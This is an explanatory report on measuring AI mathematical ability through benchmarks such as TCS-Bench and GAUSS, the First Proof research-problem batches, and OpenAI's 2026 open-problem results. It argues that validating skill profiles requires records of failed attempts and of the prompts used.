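TCS-Bench tasks supply the definitions and earlier results that a proof needs. The designers can make old material harder by removing some of those results, so that the model has to prove them first. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 33% and GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68%.

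Keeping a skill profile current would take more work than MathArena does now. The August edition of ArXivMath had 57 questions, which took about a day of human review. GAUSS would need roughly 2,500 items for a ten-point margin on every sub-skill, and reviewing them at that rate would take about 44 days, even if new papers supplied enough questions for each sub-skill.

### Research problems with unpublished solutions

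The natural way to test the criterion validity of skill scores is to compare them with research results. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems they have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published, so no model can have read them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI systems solved more than half of the first ten problems in February 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

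For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves without human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven problems were each solved by at least one system, counting solutions that needed only minor corrections. Two or three experts reviewed each of the 39 solutions, and they did not always agree. The reviewers of one solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

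Three of the problems in First Proof show how systems handle the steps of transfer (noticing a method, translating the problem and carrying the method out), although First Proof doesn't give a score for transfer.

In a problem about weighted coins, the obstacle was noticing a link to a known conjecture. The weights add up to 1, each coin lands heads with probability p, and the task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The paper's main idea was to connect this with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many groups of k numbers from a collection must have a non-negative sum if the whole collection does. None of the four systems made the connection. One derived a condition that, after rescaling, is a case of the conjecture, but didn't recognise it and so missed a published theorem that settles the question for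 very small p. It did prove the inequality for a new family of values, p = 2/k for every whole number k ≥ 6.

Another problem required adapting an argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The difficulty was mostly in carrying out the method. Two systems found a workable strategy but did not prove the main technical steps, and a third relied on a definition it had made up.

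Three systems succeeded on a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof. Richard Schwartz had proved how short a paper Möbius band can be, and his new problem replaced smooth bending with maps that stretch or shrink the edges of triangles. He expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve it fairly quickly. The systems could download papers during the test, so their success may have involved learning from reading as well as transfer. Some copied Schwartz's labels without citing him.

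Some answers also showed evidence of new ideas. On a problem about random processes, a system called ProofCouncil gave a correct proof that differed from the authors' and established a stronger intermediate result. The authors had needed four to five weeks for the problem. On a problem in algebraic combinatorics, three systems found valid answers that differed from the authors' and from one another. But on a geometry problem, no system came close to a solution, and one cited a nonexistent theorem in its claimed proof.

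The systems had improved by the third batch in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. With only ten problems, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 55–100% for ProofCouncil and 35–93% for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are also hard to compare with a single model's skill profile. ProofCouncil combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Three of the five systems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, so they are not five independent cases. Persistence also affects the results. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes an AI that solved a problem in the second batch with a strategy that the human authors had thought of but found too tedious.

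### The new theorems of 2026

AI systems have also solved many problems that no human had solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

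Some of the results are examples of transfer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick from ergodic theory, the study of long-run behaviour in systems that change over time. The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat at small scales, with a different kind of object. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer had already used the trick in a published paper on curvature, but applying it to both problems required seeing that it was relevant.

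One useful sign of a new idea's value is whether other people can use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of clever new ideas in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to find further uses. This had already happened with the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI published in May 2026. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). Such reuse is much better evidence that a model has invented a method than a second solution to a 1977 olympiad problem is.

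Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release (21%) were counterexamples, which suggests that AI is good at more than searching for counterexamples. The best-known result of the year was also a proof of a general statement. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

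These results show that AI can prove general statements as well as refute them, but they don't show which skills it used. A counterexample may come from a long search or, as with unit distances, from a technique that others can build on.

### The missing failures

A list of solved problems can't validate a skill score without a record of the failed attempts. Suppose a model scores 80% for transfer and 40% for abstraction, and its developer publishes 60 results that needed transfer and 30 that needed abstraction. The ratio of results matches the ratio of scores, but it could also occur if the model attempted twice as many transfer problems and solved the same share of each kind.

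| Skill needed | Skill score | Published results | Problems attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80% | 60 | 600 | 10% |
| Abstraction | 40% | 30 | 150 | 20% |

The model was twice as successful on the problems that needed abstraction, which is the opposite of what its profile predicts. This wouldn't prove the profile wrong, because the research problems might differ in difficulty, but the conflict wouldn't have been visible from the published results alone.

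OpenAI's release gives the total number of problems the model attempted, which Leech and colleagues report as about 4,000. The model therefore produced a published result for about 9% of them and a full solution for about 6%. To check a skill score, researchers would also need to know which problems it failed and what skills those required. They would need the prompts as well, because the model doesn't have to notice a method that the prompt suggests. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs.

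Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes up to August had come on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which may not be typical of mathematics. Some problems labelled "open" have also already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website about Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these had been solved years earlier. A model that finds an old solution has shown skill at searching the literature, not at solving the problem.

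Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the published successes an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to research. To answer other questions, Epoch AI has compiled a fixed list of open problems, where every unsolved problem remains visible. According to the list's page, contributors rate how important a solution would be and estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried to find one. Epoch AI doesn't use difficulty for AI as a criterion for choosing problems.

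A proper check of skill scores would add two steps. Experts would label the skills each problem seems to require before any model tried it, and researchers would give several models the same budget and record every attempt. They could then see whether models with high transfer scores did especially well on the problems that call for transfer. First Proof comes close, because it publishes failed solutions and describes the main idea and difficulty of each problem in advance. But at ten problems every four months or so, it would take about three years to collect 100, and the models would change many times in that period.
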